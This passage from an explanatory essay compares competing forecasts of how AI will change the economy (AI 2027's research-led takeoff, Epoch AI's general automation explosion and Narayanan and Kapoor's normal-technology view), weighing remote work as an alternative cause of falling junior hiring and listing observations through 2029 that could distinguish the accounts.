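Remote work, rather than AI, may explain the drop in hiring of beginners. Programming, customer service and other jobs exposed to AI also moved into people's homes after 2020, and beginners learn less when they rarely sit near experienced colleagues. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers who worked in the same building as their whole team received 22% more comments on their code than those with a distant teammate. Employers who cannot train beginners well might stop hiring them even without AI.

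Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested for this in 2025, and the pattern remained when they left out jobs that people could do from home. The timing also favours AI, since remote work surged in 2020 and the gap opened after late 2022. But interest rates were also rising then and technology companies were cutting staff, so timing alone proves little. If remote work is the cause, the gap should narrow at employers that have called staff back to the office, whereas if AI is the cause, it should keep widening and start to reach workers in their thirties.

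Demand for skilled trades is the least useful indicator for telling the accounts apart. An investment boom as large as the one in data centres would raise electricians' wages under any of them, and *AI 2027* describes office workers moving into construction in large numbers in 2028. Higher pay for plumbers and nurses far from any data centre would be more informative, because it would suggest that AI had made computer work so cheap that physical work had become the scarce input.

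### Fast research with slow physical change

The three accounts do not exhaust the possibilities. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander separates two sets of obstacles. Some, such as a shortage of compute, slow AI progress itself. Others, such as regulations and the time needed to build factories, slow its effect on the economy. If both sets are strong, he writes, AI gets a little better, automates a little more, and takes off gradually over decades. Removing one set at a time gives two further cases:

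| | Factories and rules change slowly | Factories and rules change fast |
|---|---|---|
| **AI research needs ever more compute** | Gradual change over decades | General automation explosion |
| **AI research speeds itself up** | Rapid progress in software, slow change elsewhere | The robot economy of *AI 2027* |

The case at the bottom left deserves the most attention, because AI research has become easier to automate while robots and building sites remain slow. AI might then quickly prove theorems, write software and find security holes, while houses, hospitals and roads changed little. A model could propose a new drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to wait months or years for patient results. Even in the *AI 2027* scenario, new medicines pass through the American regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" speed.

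Kokotajlo himself described a similar future in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Asked about 2030, he said that if the next few years went well, most people's lives might be largely the same, while robot factories in nearby special economic zones made everything they needed. Economic growth would then soar before most people's surroundings changed much.

Uneven change of this kind also weakens one of Epoch AI's conclusions. Research may add less to output than ordinary work does but still matter more to governments. A country whose AI led in hacking, chip design and weapons could gain a large military advantage without much economic growth, and its rivals might respond long before any wave of layoffs.

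In another mix of the two, broad use comes first and feeds the research. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks whether developers can create human-level AI at all without learning from its use in the world. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario on the forum LessWrong, AI companies run short of data, so they compete for customers, whose use of the products brings in money, chips and more data. The scenario calls 2028 to 2030 "the 1% AI economy", and in those years household robots are about as common and reliable as Waymo's cars were in 2025. If the label means AI revenue equal to 1% of world output, the two leading companies alone would reach it by about the end of 2028 at their recent growth rates, though few companies keep tripling at that size.

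### What would tell the accounts apart?

Forecasts of technology have a better record than forecasts of its social effects. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* was "eerily accurate" about AI systems but wrong about their effect on society, and Kokotajlo concedes the error. Claims about public reaction therefore deserve the most doubt, whoever makes them. The table lists what each account implies through 2029, showing only the direction of change where supporters have given no number.

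| Observation | Research-led takeoff | General automation explosion | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress at a company whose stock of chips barely grows | Several times faster | Little faster | Either, with little effect outside the company |
| The strongest models | Developers keep them for research for many months | Developers sell them widely | Available, but most customers use them lightly |
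| Job losses | Programmers first, others suddenly after a research breakthrough | Many occupations, before science speeds up | Jobs change, with few mass layoffs |
| Growth in American output per hour (1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022) | Near normal, then a jump | A sustained rise while people still run the laboratories | A small, gradual rise |
| Companies reporting higher profits from AI | A late surge | A steady climb across industries | Slow gains, mostly at firms that reorganise |
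| Robot production | A million a month by the end of 2028 | Growth as robots earn their cost in ordinary jobs | A small share of physical work |

The speed of AI progress should provide the earliest evidence, because it does not depend on factories or customers. It is also the hardest to observe from outside, since a company can improve its models by using more chips and attribute the gains to better algorithms. An acceleration would favour *AI 2027* over Erdil and Barnett, but it would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. They admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement, but they still expect the obstacles outside the laboratory to remain.

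For the same reason, an impressive new model is poor evidence on its own. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, some disappointed readers adopted Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The two found this strange, because their argument never depended on models ceasing to improve. They are developing the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for testing AI agents, to give early warning when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. If a field passed that threshold and then changed within a year or two, it would seriously weaken their case. If the field hardly changed for five years, a shortage of capable AI could no longer explain the delay.
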